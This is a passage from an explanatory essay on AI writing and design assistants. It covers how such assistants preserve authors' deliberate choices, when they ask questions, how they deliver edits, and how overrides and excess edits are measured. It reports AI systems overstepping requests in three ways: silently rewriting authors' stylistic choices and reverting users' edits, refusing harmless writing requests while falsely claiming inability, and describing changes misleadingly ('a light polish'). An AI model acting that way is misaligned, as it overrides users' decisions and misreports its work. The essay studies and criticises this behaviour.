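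The participants then rated how much each text felt like their own, from 1 to 7. Ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the cover letter than for the unassisted email. Using the writing sample raised ownership by 0.43 points, a little under half of the loss. It also increased the AI's share of the final text by about five percentage points, from roughly 30%. Both presumably rose because the AI's words sounded more like the participants' own.

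The study used only one model, one session and one sample per person. Each kind of help went with a different kind of document, so part of the drop may come from the difference between an email and a cover letter. The comparison between people with and without a sample doesn't have that problem, but it measured a feeling of ownership, not whether the AI preserved anyone's choices. Five general descriptions would also be too coarse for preserving those choices. "Informal, with short sentences" fits the ferry paragraph, but an assistant would need the sample itself to recognise particular choices, such as leaving out the quotation marks.

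A user's past edits are another kind of sample. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had people revise ten AI summaries in a row for children or for busy managers. For some participants, GPT-4o received up to five of their previous revisions before it wrote the next summary. They edited the last summary about as much as the first. In another group, GPT-4o kept a written list of the preferences it inferred, and the amount of editing fell. But those participants showed signs of fatigue and had mostly cut sentences, so the researchers doubt that this method was better. The list could also be too vague to be useful. GPT-4o recorded that a user had shortened a summary significantly, but not by how much, and its later summaries were no shorter.

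Only 30 people remained in the final sample, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But when GPT-4o also played the user, both methods appeared to work after a single round. GPT-4o also wrote differently from the human users. Its revisions for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for theirs. Results from simulated users therefore need some caution, including those in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), which learns preferences by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

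### When the instruction is a matter of taste

Even an explicit instruction needs interpreting if it uses a word like "witty" or "warm", because the model may understand the word differently from the user. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, looked for such differences by building two thesauruses, one from the model's behaviour and one from people's expectations.

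To build the model's thesaurus, they first had it respond to a prompt such as "write an enthusiastic article about cats" and saved the article. They then took the same prompt without "enthusiastic". A language model represents a prompt internally as lists of numbers, and the researchers calculated how those numbers would have to shift to make the saved article more likely:

v(w) = ∇ₑ log p(o_w | x)

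Here w is the subjective word, o_w is the article written with it, x is the plain prompt, and e is the model's representation of part of that prompt. The gradient ∇ₑ gives the direction of change in e that raises the article's probability fastest. Averaging the gradient over 100 prompts gives one direction per word. If two words have nearly the same direction, they change the model's writing in nearly the same way.

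For the human thesaurus, three annotators looked at pairs of qualities and judged whether they would expect a request for one to bring the other. A judgement counted only if all three agreed. In a cheaper version, a language model replaced the annotators. The researchers then looked for clashes, pairs of words that had similar effects on the model although people would not expect it. They tested these pairs on real requests, using GPT-4 to compare what the model wrote when the request included one of the words and when it didn't.

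When Mistral 7B edited its answers to be "witty", they became more "harassing" 78% of the time. When Llama 3 8B wrote "enthusiastic" articles, they were more "dishonest" 97% of the time. In one of these articles, about the James Webb Space Telescope, the model wrote that water vapour on Mars might be a sign of life.

These rates don't describe subjective words in general, because the method searches for the worst pairs. In one comparison, the clashes it found appeared in 80% of Llama's outputs on average, compared with 48% for pairs chosen only from the annotators' judgements. "More dishonest" can also mean only slightly more dishonest. Both models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well have different gaps, or fewer.

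An assistant can reduce the risk of misinterpreting a vague request by stating the specific changes it plans to make. If the ferry paragraph's author asks for something "warmer", the assistant could say that it will soften the father's reply and leave the facts and the rhythm alone. The author can then correct that interpretation before it affects every sentence.

### When to ask

Asking is worthwhile when a wrong guess would cost more than the question. Suppose the assistant's best guess is wrong with probability p, a wrong guess costs the user L, and reading and answering a question costs c. If the answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

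p × L > c.

Suppose the author wants a proofread, and the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that the missing full stop at the end of the story is a slip. If the assistant leaves the ending alone and is wrong, the author can add the full stop in five seconds, so the expected loss is 1.5 seconds and a ten-second question isn't worth asking. If this is the last check before a magazine prints the story, L, the loss from a wrong guess, is far larger and the question is worth asking. L is also larger if the user is unlikely to notice the mistake, as when the assistant silently overrides a choice. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes the same relationship, in which uncertainty matters most when mistakes are serious, as an account of when people ask for clarification.

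*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of calculation into a working system. The system lists several things the user might want, predicts how the user would answer a question in each case, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering task, it relied less on questions when users could correct its answers afterwards. Neither task was creative and the users were language models, so the results support the method more than any particular rate of asking.

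An assistant can also reduce the number of questions the user has to answer. It can ask about several oddities at once, as in "Is the unusual punctuation deliberate?" *SpecEval* (2025) quotes an earlier OpenAI rule that suggests replacing trivial questions with a stated assumption the user can correct, such as "I've treated the punctuation as deliberate."

### Predicting what the user will ask for next

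An assistant that makes an unrequested improvement is guessing that the user would have wanted it. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested a closely related skill, which is predicting the changes users ask for. It used real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025 in which the assistant had produced something and the user then asked for a change. The material was most often code, followed by documents. Each model saw the conversation up to the user's request and made five guesses at what the request would be.

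A second model, Claude Haiku 5.5, split the actual request into separate requirements. For example, "Use Australian addresses, remove the numbering and give me 100 entries" has three. A guess counted as correct only if it satisfied all of them, though it could add details that didn't conflict with them. A human annotator checked 100 guesses and agreed with Claude's verdict on 93.

The best of the eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, was right on its first guess in 28% of the 1,136 test conversations and within five guesses in 47%. The weakest was right within five guesses in 10%. A fixed list of five popular requests, such as "make it shorter", included a right answer in 17%.

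Prediction worked best when the request was simple and added no new information. GPT-6.1 Sol's five guesses included the right one for 66% of requests with a single requirement, but for 13% of those with three or more. They succeeded 57% of the time when the request added no information, as with shortening or translating, and 18% of the time when it did. For example, one user wanted an email to mention that the team could hold a training session during its regular Monday meeting, but the conversation hadn't included anything about that meeting before.

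Kikuta also trained a model to decide when the guesses were good enough to show. With a strict setting, the success rate of GPT-6.1 Sol's five guesses rose from 47% to 62%, but the system showed suggestions in only 28% of conversations and withheld most of the correct ones.

The 28% figure matters most for unrequested improvements. A list of five guesses with one good one is useful when the user can choose from it, but an assistant that applied all five would make up to four changes the user hadn't asked for. The test was also easier than deciding whether to make an unrequested improvement, because every user in it went on to request an edit, while an assistant making that decision must consider that the user may want no change. These users were mostly revising the assistant's work, which people are probably more willing to change than their own.

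The test was also strict because a user may welcome a change they would never have thought to request. But that is a reason for the assistant to suggest the change rather than make it without asking.

### Which of the ferry paragraph's oddities look deliberate?

Suppose the author had asked for a proofread instead of a spelling correction, and the assistant had only the 100 words to go on.

| Oddity | Evidence in the paragraph | Deliberate? |
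| --- | --- | --- |
| "Late the way it was always late." | It picks up "late" from the sentence before, and another fragment follows | Almost certainly |
| "smoked and watched the water and smoked" | The verb comes back at the end of the same sentence, which is hard to do by accident | Almost certainly |
| "Gulls." | It has its own capital and full stop, and it is the second fragment | Almost certainly |
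| "He looked at me." twice | The author repeats words elsewhere, but a pasting accident would look the same | Probably |
| No quotation marks around "No" | Both marks are missing, but there is only one line of direct speech | Probably |
| A comma joining two sentences about the letter | It happens once, in a sentence that also has a misspelling | Unclear |
| The lower-case opening | The paragraph has only one opening to judge by | Unclear |
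| No full stop at the end | Every other sentence has one | Unclear |

Another reader might rank one or two of these higher or lower. The lower-case opening and the missing full stop each make it somewhat more likely that the other was deliberate, because together they make the paragraph start and stop as if in the middle of something. But both could also result from the author carelessly copying the passage out of a longer document.

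A few more pages of the author's fiction would settle most of the doubtful cases, and would help much more than the author's emails. Dialogue is common in fiction, so the assistant would soon see whether the author ever uses quotation marks. It would also see whether commas often join full sentences. If other sections also began in lower case and ended without a full stop, the pattern would be clear. An earlier draft that ended with a full stop would also be good evidence that the omission was deliberate, since the author must have taken it out.

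Without that evidence, the assistant should leave all eight oddities as they are and mention the three unclear ones in a single sentence.

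## Making changes and suggestions the user can see and refuse

Even an assistant that has worked out which choices to leave alone will sometimes get one wrong, so the user needs to be able to spot the mistake and reverse it. How easy that is depends on how the assistant delivers its work. Suppose again that the author of the ferry paragraph asks for spelling corrections. This would be a good reply:

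> I corrected three spellings: "received", "separate" and "finally". I left everything else as you wrote it.
>
> the ferry was late again. Late the way it was always late. My father stood at the rail and smoked and watched the water and smoked. Gulls. The quay smelled of diesel. He had received the letter on Monday, he had not opened it. I asked if it was from her. No, he said. I wanted to move it to a separate pocket, a dry one, before the rain got in. He looked at me. He looked at me. Behind him the town lights came on one by one. The boat came, finally, and nobody we knew was on it

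This would be a bad one:

> I've fixed the spelling and given the passage a light polish, keeping your voice intact.
>
> The ferry was late again, as it always was. My father stood at the rail, smoking and watching the water. Gulls cried overhead. The quay smelled of diesel. He had received the letter on Monday, but he had not opened it. I asked if it was from her. "No," he said. I wanted to move it to a separate pocket, a dry one, before the rain got in. He looked at me. Behind him, the town lights came on one by one. Finally, the boat came, and nobody we knew was on it.

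The bad reply corrects the same three words but also undoes all eight of the author's choices. The author can tell from "a light polish" that something else changed, but not where, and "keeping your voice intact" discourages them from looking. If they notice the change to the gulls and want the old wording back, they have to retype the sentence, or return to the original and correct the spelling by hand.

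The good reply lists its changes, so the author can check them in seconds. But the list may be incomplete, because a model that retypes all 100 words may alter one by accident. The program around the model can compare the two versions and show every difference, including a stray capital "T" that the reply didn't mention.

### Five ways to deliver a change

| | What the user can notice | How the user refuses | How the user undoes it |
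| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting in place | Only what they find by comparing the result with the original | By restoring the old wording by hand | Usually all at once, by going back to the old version |
| Tracked changes | Every insertion and deletion, where it happens | By rejecting changes one at a time | By rejecting them later, as long as the marks remain |
| Comments tied to a passage | What the assistant would change, and where | By ignoring the comment | There is nothing to undo until the user acts on a comment |
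| Alternatives side by side | The overall difference, though small changes are easy to miss | By keeping the original | By going back to the original, which is still there |
| Adjustable controls | Which settings the assistant changed, and by how much | By turning a control down or removing it | By removing the control, which restores the old settings |

Tracked changes suit the spelling request best, because the author would see three marks and could quickly accept or reject each one. They work less well for heavy rewriting. The bad reply would leave marks in a dozen places, with the spelling corrections scattered among them, and an author in a hurry might accept everything just to get the spelling fixed.

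Assistants can reduce this problem by grouping changes by type. The author could then accept all the spelling corrections with one click and consider any style changes separately.

### Direct edits and comments

Writers care a good deal about whether an assistant suggests a change or makes it. For *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 writers, including academics, professional novelists and hobbyists. The writers consistently said that being able to accept, reject or modify suggestions was non-negotiable. One novelist said that suggestions in a pop-up window wouldn't affect their sense of owning the text, but that they would probably lose some ownership if the AI inserted words directly.

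The writers described how they would feel and did not compare two working tools, so the interviews are better evidence of what writers want than of how direct insertion affects them. Their preferences also depended on the job. The same novelist was happy to delegate most of the work of writing up a research paper because the format is so rigid. Another writer would let AI do "almost all the work" on an unimportant email. Rewriting in place is fine for text like that.

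Some writers wanted to be able to switch the assistant off entirely while they were absorbed in drafting. The novelist also wanted to switch off particular corrections, such as the one for comma splices. A comma splice joins two full sentences with a comma, as in the ferry paragraph's sentence about the letter, and has become common in fiction. With such a switch, an author could rule out that correction once and still get help with other punctuation.

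When an assistant makes suggestions as comments, the text doesn't change until the writer acts. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared comments with an ordinary chat window. Its system has the model quote the exact words each comment refers to, and discards the comment if those words aren't in the document. If the words appear more than once, as "He looked at me." does in the ferry paragraph, the system adds surrounding text to identify the right place.

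Twenty-two university students revised four essays in Microsoft Word, spending up to eight minutes on each. They used comments for two essays and chat for the other two. With each tool, they worked on grammar, word choice and style in one essay and on structure and argument in the other.

| | Chat | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the essay changed (grammar, word choice and style) | 22.5% | 6.8% |
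| Words per paste (grammar, word choice and style) | 199 | 35 |
| Agreement with "It felt like I was in control" | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Agreement with "I am the main contributor" | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Mental demand, out of 100 | 52 | 81 |
| Effort, out of 100 | 41 | 73 |

With chat, students tended to paste in large blocks of rewritten text. One said they had more or less copied the whole revised essay and thought it looked good. Comments came in small pieces, so students had to decide on each one. When the task was to improve structure, the share of the essay that changed didn't differ significantly between the two tools, which makes sense because reorganising an essay changes a lot of it.

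The students were revising supplied exam essays, so they had no choices of their own to protect. Smaller changes aren't necessarily better, and Lou and colleagues didn't report how many of the extra changes made with chat were unnecessary. Still, the result shows that the form of the advice affects how much of a text people replace.

It also shows what the extra control costs. Students got about 14 comments per essay, and at that density a novel would get thousands. Lou and colleagues see the extra effort as useful because it keeps writers thinking. That may be true for a student, but a novelist who has to dismiss 400 comments about deliberate fragments will probably stop reading them. (Lou and colleagues also recommend tracked changes, but they didn't test them.)

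### Adjustable image edits

In a picture, a colour change can affect every pixel, so marking each difference would be useless. An assistant can instead give the user the settings behind the edit. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) presents Atelier, an image editor that does this. If a user asks it to "make the leaves pop", it proposes sliders for leaf contrast and crisp detail, with starting values. The user can open the leaf contrast slider to see the ordinary settings it controls. In one example, moving the slider from 100 to 128 raised the contrast setting from 20 to 49 and lowered the blacks from −12 to −44.

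The user can adjust any of these settings or dismiss the proposal to restore the previous values. This works because the sliders change brightness, contrast and colour by known amounts and don't regenerate the picture. When an edit needs new content, a separate image model generates it and Atelier puts it on a separate layer. Users can also compare the picture with its earlier state, or duplicate it and edit the copy alongside the original.

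Atelier also prevents one kind of persistent steering by not letting the main slider change a value the user has set by hand. Similarly, after an author restores "Gulls.", a prose assistant could lock the sentence against later edits unless the author asks for a change there.

Twelve people with intermediate or professional experience each edited two photographs, one with the AI's proposed controls and one without them. Both versions had the same manual controls and AI tools for selecting objects and generating new content. Eleven people preferred the version with proposed controls, and the twelfth had no preference. Participants made about 26 manual changes to settings per minute with the proposals, compared with 11 without them. On average, they accepted only about a third of the proposals unchanged.

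Even so, participants rated their control significantly lower when the AI proposed the controls. In a direct comparison, six felt more in control without the proposals, three felt more in control with them, and three saw no difference.

The interviews suggest two reasons. People could change a setting without understanding why the AI had proposed it, and the proposals influenced what they considered doing. One participant said they were more likely to accept a suggestion that fitted the project, even if they would never have thought of it themselves. Another wanted to be able to turn the AI off completely, because after even a glimpse of its version "you're already being primed very quickly".

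An assistant could address the first problem by giving a short reason with each control, such as "The leaves are nearly as dark as the background." The second is harder, because a user who removes an edit still remembers seeing it. The study had only 12 people and 20 minutes per photograph, so it can't show whether the feeling of lost control would fade with practice.

### When designer and agent work at the same time

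All of this assumes that the assistant finishes before the user responds. But an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, may work for several minutes, during which the user may want to edit the same thing. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this with professional designers using Figma, a program for designing websites and apps.

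In the first study, ten designers gave spoken requests to an agent that worked on their page in visible steps. In each cycle, the agent chose from 38 operations, such as drawing a rectangle, carried them out, and checked the result against its plan. The designers spent 15 minutes on one section of a web page and 25 minutes on a whole page.

Watching the agent work helped users understand it. "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening," one said. It also made them want to join in. Some wanted to copy a half-finished element into their own design, and others wanted to show the agent what they meant by changing something directly.

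However, the agent couldn't tell the designers' changes from its own. It tracked how the page as a whole had changed, so if a designer moved a heading, the agent might treat the new position as a fault. It sometimes misread or reverted the designers' edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent worked and saved their ideas for the interview afterwards. Six designers also said that experience with other AI agents had already made them reluctant to interrupt.

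An agent that reverts one of a user's edits can discourage the user from making many others. A record of the session might then show very few overrides because the user had given up editing.

Son and colleagues then built a second agent, CLEO, which handles the user's edits in four steps:

1. Before starting, CLEO compares the page with how it looked at the end of the last task. The agent was idle in between, so any difference is the designer's work.
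2. While working, it compares the page with what its own operations should have produced. If it made a blue button and the button is now green, the designer changed it.
3. It decides whether the edit changes the plan. By default it keeps the plan exactly as it was, and it updates it only if the edit contradicts the overall direction or shows a fundamental change of mind. Minor changes to styling don't count, but anything the designer says aloud takes priority.
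4. It leaves the designer's edit in place unless the designer asks for a change. If the designer has copied one of its elements, it works only on the original. If the designer has finished part of the task, it does only the rest.

When a user makes an edit, CLEO decides whether its own plan still makes sense, and it is instructed to keep the edit either way. It therefore doesn't need to decide exactly whether the edit is an instruction or separate work. This is sensible because CLEO can misunderstand an edit without destroying it.

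The arrangement works less well when a designer edits one thing as an example, such as rounding the corners of one button to show how all of them should look. Under its rules, CLEO treats this as a minor styling change, so it may leave the other buttons square. Son and colleagues recommend that agents consider how widely the user wants an edit to apply.

CLEO also gets detailed information only about the outermost elements on the page, so it can miss a change to the text inside a card. Its instructions say that "over-completion is preferred to under-completion", so it could easily make improvements the user didn't request.

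Twelve designers, with about four years' experience on average, used CLEO to fill in a section of an existing web page and then to design a page from scratch. The next day they watched recordings of their work and explained what they had been doing. The researchers analysed 255 turns, each a single request and everything the agent did in response.

| What the designer did while CLEO worked | Share of turns |
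| --- | --- |
| Watched it | 70.20% |
| Did something else | 69.41% |
| Worked alongside it or reused its unfinished work | 33.73% |
| Gave it new spoken directions | 26.67% |
| Stopped it | 7.06% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these things in one turn. In the 33.73% of turns with concurrent work, they adjusted the element CLEO was working on, finished a part it hadn't reached, or took a copy to develop separately. Seven of the 12 said it was easier to show the agent a fine adjustment than to describe it.

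Some designers discovered what they wanted only by watching the agent CLEO work. A designer may have no opinion about the spacing between two pictures until the agent gets it wrong. So an agent for creative work has to accept choices the user makes partway through a task, even if they weren't in the original request.

In 29.80% of turns, designers worked on something else the whole time, so they couldn't have noticed an override as it happened. The agent would need to leave a list of its changes for them to check later. Four designers also said they sometimes let a problem stand because they were busy and correcting the agent was a burden, so their silence didn't mean they approved.

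The second study shows that designers will often work alongside an agent built to preserve their edits. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that CLEO reverted fewer edits than the first agent.

### How to disagree

An assistant that disagrees with a choice should say so once, give its reason, offer its own version beside the user's, and carry out the user's choice. It should raise the matter again only if something changes. Suppose the ferry paragraph's author asks for a proofread but says to keep the comma in the sentence about the letter. The assistant could reply:

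> I've kept the comma. It's the only one in the passage that joins two full sentences, so some readers may think it's a mistake. The alternative would be "He had received the letter on Monday. He had not opened it."

The author gets the edit they asked for without having to argue for it. The assistant's reason is specific enough for the author to weigh, unlike "this would flow better." The assistant gives its honest opinion but puts the alternative in the message rather than the draft, so the author can refuse it by doing nothing.

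If the author next asks for a synonym for "quay", the assistant shouldn't mention the comma. It would have a good reason to raise it again if the author asked for a second opinion or said the story was going to a magazine that rejects such commas. A new conversation isn't a good reason, so if the assistant keeps notes between conversations, it should record that the author has decided to keep the comma.

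Offering an alternative still influences the user, as the participant who felt "primed" by Atelier pointed out. The assistant can reduce this influence by asking a question or offering to show its version instead of writing it out. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity*. Of their 30 participants, 15 wrote story outlines, while the other 15 secretly played the AI, choosing or editing suggestions that a language model had drafted. Each writer did two 45-minute sessions, one with sentences they could add to the story with a click and the other with exploratory proposals phrased as questions, which they couldn't paste in.

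Writers reported more autonomy and a stronger sense of ownership with the questions, but they also found the work more mentally demanding and felt more time pressure. One writer, however, felt more in control with the ready-made sentences. The study covered plot ideas, not criticism of existing choices. The people playing the AI could also watch the writers and hear them think aloud, which probably improved their timing.

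Yin and colleagues also looked for sessions in which the AI contributed a lot and the writer still felt in charge. They estimated the writer's creative progress from how much the words in each new stretch of text differed from those already in the story:

D(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)]

Here P(k) is the frequency of word k in the new text and Q(k) is its frequency in the earlier text. The researchers added up these scores and divided the total by a measure of how closely the writer's text resembled the AI's suggestions. Sessions with a higher ratio tended to have both a larger perceived AI contribution and more autonomy. They take this as a sign that the AI was inspiring writers instead of writing for them.

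That may be right, but the formula measures new vocabulary, not creativity. The second "He looked at me." in the ferry paragraph would add very little to the score, although the repetition is one of the paragraph's more deliberate effects. The writers' own ratings are better evidence, and they suggest that an assistant can offer a finished alternative to someone in a hurry, and ask a question when the user wants to find the words themselves.

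None of these studies tested the whole procedure for disagreeing. The procedure applies only when the assistant has a good reason to comment, since people can find unrequested help threatening.

### Friction the user has asked for

Some researchers think assistants should sometimes create *friction*, deliberate obstacles that make the user stop and think. The strongest kind is a refusal. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how 22 creative writers reacted when an AI refused ordinary, harmless requests.

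Each writer brought three requests from their own work, one each for planning, drafting and reviewing. GPT-4o first answered them normally. The researchers then had it refuse the same requests in five tones, from romantic to harshly critical, and in one version it first asked about the writer's motive. Each writer read at least 18 refusals. In every refusal, GPT-4o explained why the writer shouldn't use AI for the task and suggested three other activities, such as visiting a café or park for inspiration.

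Some writers welcomed the AI's refusals. One had been ready to edit whatever the AI produced, but after a refusal decided to look for other people's experiences first, to make the story more realistic. Another wanted refusals "for any creative process" because they saw the effort as good for the brain.

Others found the refusals merely disruptive. One writer said a refusal would spoil their enjoyment if they already knew what they wanted. Another worried they might give up if the AI refused at the beginning, when their ideas were still unclear. Writers generally expected the AI to do as they asked on technical tasks, such as looking up a fact or correcting only the grammar, so refusing those requests would be a poor way to encourage reflection.

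The writers knew the AI would refuse, and they commented on sample refusals instead of writing a whole piece with the AI. Nobody measured whether their writing or habits improved. The study shows when writers think a refusal could be useful, but not whether refusals help.

A refusal leaves the work untouched, so it isn't an override, but it does take away the user's decision to get help. Qin and colleagues found that writers differed a good deal in what they would accept, and suggest letting users customise when and how the AI refuses.

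Friction is most reasonable when the user has asked for it. Someone who wants to become a better writer might tell the assistant, "Don't rewrite my sentences. Just show me where they drag." An assistant that then declines to supply a new sentence is doing what the user asked. It should say that this is why it's holding back, and not pretend it can't do the job. In the study, GPT-4o said it couldn't help with requests it had answered shortly before.

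The user can also change their mind. If the same writer has a deadline in an hour and asks for a full rewrite, the assistant can briefly mention the earlier instruction, but it should then do the rewrite.

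## Measuring overrides in edited text

To measure how often an assistant overrides its users, a tester has to know what the users chose. Studies of AI editing mostly skip this step. They compare the text before and after editing and count the changes, so a corrected typo can count as much as a ruined ending.

A more direct test has five steps:

1. Collect works whose authors have marked their own aesthetic choices.
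2. Fix the wording of one request that covers none of the marked choices, such as "Correct the spelling."
3. Run the assistant on every work, and keep both the edited text and the message that comes with it.
4. Have a program list every difference between the original and the edited text, down to single capitals and full stops.
5. Have each author judge the differences.

Writers need to mark their aesthetic choices before they see any output. A writer who sees a fragment changed to "Gulls cried overhead." may decide only then that the fragment was important, or that it never mattered. The works should also be unpublished, because a model may reproduce the oddities of a famous novel it has memorized.

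Only the author can do the marking, and not every difference will concern a choice. Participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* reported correcting facts in about 31% of the LLM drafts they revised. So in step 5, authors should say whether each difference undid a choice, changed the meaning or fixed a mistake. If an author prefers the assistant's version of something they had marked, the change is still an override, but the tester should record the preference.

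The results give two rates:

override rate = marked choices the assistant changed unasked / all marked choices

silent override rate = marked choices the assistant changed unasked and didn't report / all marked choices

These are working definitions, not standard measures, and they leave some details to the tester. A change counts as reported only if the author could find it from the message, so "I've given the passage a light polish" doesn't count as reporting any change. But if the program around the model marks every change on the page, the author can find them all even when the message mentions none. The tester should therefore say whether the silent rate covers only the model's message or the whole product.

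The tester should also check whether the assistant made the requested edits, because an assistant that returns every text unchanged has an override rate of zero but doesn't help the user.

### The ferry paragraph, scored

Suppose a writer marks the eight oddities in the ferry paragraph and asks the assistant to correct the spelling. The assistant corrects the three misspellings and also replaces 14 other words. It tells the writer, "I corrected the spelling and added the missing full stop."

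| Change | Marked choice? | Reported? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "recieved", "seperate" and "finaly" corrected | No (requested) | Yes |
| "the" becomes "The" at the start | Yes | No |
| The second "smoked" becomes "waited" | Yes | No |
| "it" becomes "it." at the end | Yes | Yes |
| "stood" becomes "leaned", "rail" becomes "railing", "quay" becomes "dock", "smelled" becomes "reeked", "diesel" becomes "fuel", "asked" becomes "wondered", "wanted" becomes "hoped", "move" becomes "transfer", "rain" becomes "drizzle", "town" becomes "harbour", "boat" becomes "vessel" | No | No |

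The assistant changed three of the eight marked choices, so the override rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. It reported one of the three, so the silent override rate is 2/8, or 25%. (A tester could also say that two-thirds of the overrides were silent. Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions, so the denominator needs stating.)

The *excess edit* is the amount of change beyond the smallest change that would satisfy the request. If a word and its punctuation count as one word, the assistant changed 17 words out of 100, but satisfying the request required changing only three. The excess edit is therefore (17 − 3)/100, or 0.14.

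The override rate and the excess edit can vary independently. Suppose another assistant fixes the spelling, capitalises the opening, adds the final full stop and turns the comma after "Monday" into a semicolon. Its override rate is also 37.5%, but its excess edit is only 0.03. An assistant that made only the 11 word swaps in the last row would have an override rate of zero but an excess edit of 0.11.

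That zero would be hard to defend. The author may well care about "quay" but never have thought to mark it. In "I wondered if it was from her. No, he said." the father also answers a question that nobody asked aloud.

### How many choices a test needs

Eight choices from one paragraph say almost nothing about an assistant in general. Suppose a tester collects 200 marked choices and finds 12 overrides, a rate of 6%. If the choices were independent of one another, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be

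[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is 0.06, n is 200 and z is 1.96. This formula, the Wilson interval, behaves better than the simpler textbook one when the rate is close to zero. It gives about 3.5% to 10.2%. An assistant with 6 overrides in 200 would get an interval of 1.4% to 6.4%, so a test of this size can't reliably tell an assistant that overrides 6% of choices from one that overrides 3%. Running both on the same works helps, because the tester can then look only at the choices they treated differently.

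The real interval is usually wider because choices cluster by author. A novelist who leaves out quotation marks does it on every page, and an assistant that puts them in once will probably keep doing it. A standard correction divides the number of choices by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of choices per author and ρ measures how alike the results are within one author's work. With 20 authors, ten choices each and a ρ of 0.2 (an invented but unremarkable value), the divisor is 2.8. The 200 choices then carry about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the interval grows to roughly 2.4% to 14.1%. Five more authors would help more than 50 extra choices from the same 20. Running the assistant five times on each work is useful for seeing how much its output varies, but it doesn't turn 200 choices into 1,000.

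### Excess edit distance in code

The best-tested way to measure excess edits comes from computer code, where a researcher can know the smallest fix exactly. For *When Models Edit Too Much*, researchers took 400 short, working Python programs and broke each with one or two tiny changes, such as replacing "<" with "<=". They kept a program only if it then failed its tests. The smallest fix is to reverse those changes, which in half the programs means changing a single token (here a keyword, name, number or symbol).

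They then asked models to repair the programs and calculated

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C),

where C is the broken program, G is the known fix and M is the model's repair. The distance d is the smallest number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn one program into the other, divided by the length of the longer program. An E of zero means that the model changed no more than it had to. The researchers calculated E only for repairs that passed the tests, so a model got no credit for leaving a broken program alone.

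Across 50 combinations of model and setting, the average excess was 0.195. The programs averaged 110 tokens, so that is about 21 unnecessary token changes per program, when the smallest fix needed fewer than two. In one case, GPT-5.4 replaced five lines with 60 to fix a bug that needed a change to one line. Both versions passed the same tests.

The excess matches people's judgement well. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. Where a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of pairs, and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. A high excess doesn't always mean over-editing, though. One annotator checked 100 repairs with a high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid fixes of a different kind, and 4 were unclear.

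The request in all these tests ended, "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." In a second round, the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 settings. The share of programs repaired correctly rose slightly, from 81.5% to 83.7%. So the models could make smaller edits without repairing fewer programs correctly. The word "complete" may have invited some of the extra work, but it was in both versions.

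The choice of model affected the excess more than the added clause did. Without the clause or extended reasoning, the excess was 0.070 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.299 for GPT-5.5. Adding the clause reduced GPT-5.5's excess to 0.157, still more than twice that of Opus 4.7 without the clause.

Stronger wording worked better still on the one small model the researchers tried it with, Qwen3-14B. Its excess was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 with the clause, 0.035 when they asked for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 when they allowed it to change at most three lines. It repaired about 79% of the programs both with the plain request and with the three-line limit. (Training a model to make small edits also helps.)

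### Why prose is harder

Almost the same method works for spelling. A tester can misspell three words in a finished story and ask the assistant to correct the spelling. The smallest fix is to restore those three words, so any other difference from the original story is an excess edit.

But most requests about prose have no smallest fix to subtract. If the writer of the ferry paragraph asks for better flow, there might be a dozen good answers of different sizes, and no test can confirm that any of them works. The developers' preference for smaller repairs may not carry over, because most unnecessary edits to code just add more to read, while in a story changing one word can do more damage than changing ten others.

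Corrections made by people can substitute for the smallest fix. Researchers in grammar correction have long used sentences by learners of English that annotators corrected with as few edits as possible. They report *precision*, the share of the model's edits that match the annotators', and *recall*, the share of the annotators' edits that the model also made. Low precision is a sign of overcorrection.

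In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 57.6% and a recall of 51.1% when asked simply to fix grammar and spelling. When the prompt required minimal edits and banned paraphrasing, precision rose to 70.2%, but recall fell to 30.7%. Adding eight examples of good corrections raised recall to 40.6% and lowered precision to 66.1%.

Asking for restraint had no drawback in code, but in edited text it made GPT-5.4 miss two-fifths of the corrections it would otherwise have got right. This is probably because a bug makes a program fail, while a clumsy preposition can look like a style choice, so a cautious model leaves it alone. For a writer with strong preferences, the restraint is worth the missed corrections, but someone about to send a job application in their second language may prefer to have them.

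Human corrections are also an imperfect standard. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes a way to check how often they are too strict. Two language models rate each correction that differs from the annotator's as worse, better or equally valid, and people decide when their ratings differ. For taste, the bigger problem is a standard that rewards unnecessary corrections. If the annotators "corrected" fragments such as "Gulls.", a model that did the same would gain precision by overriding the author.

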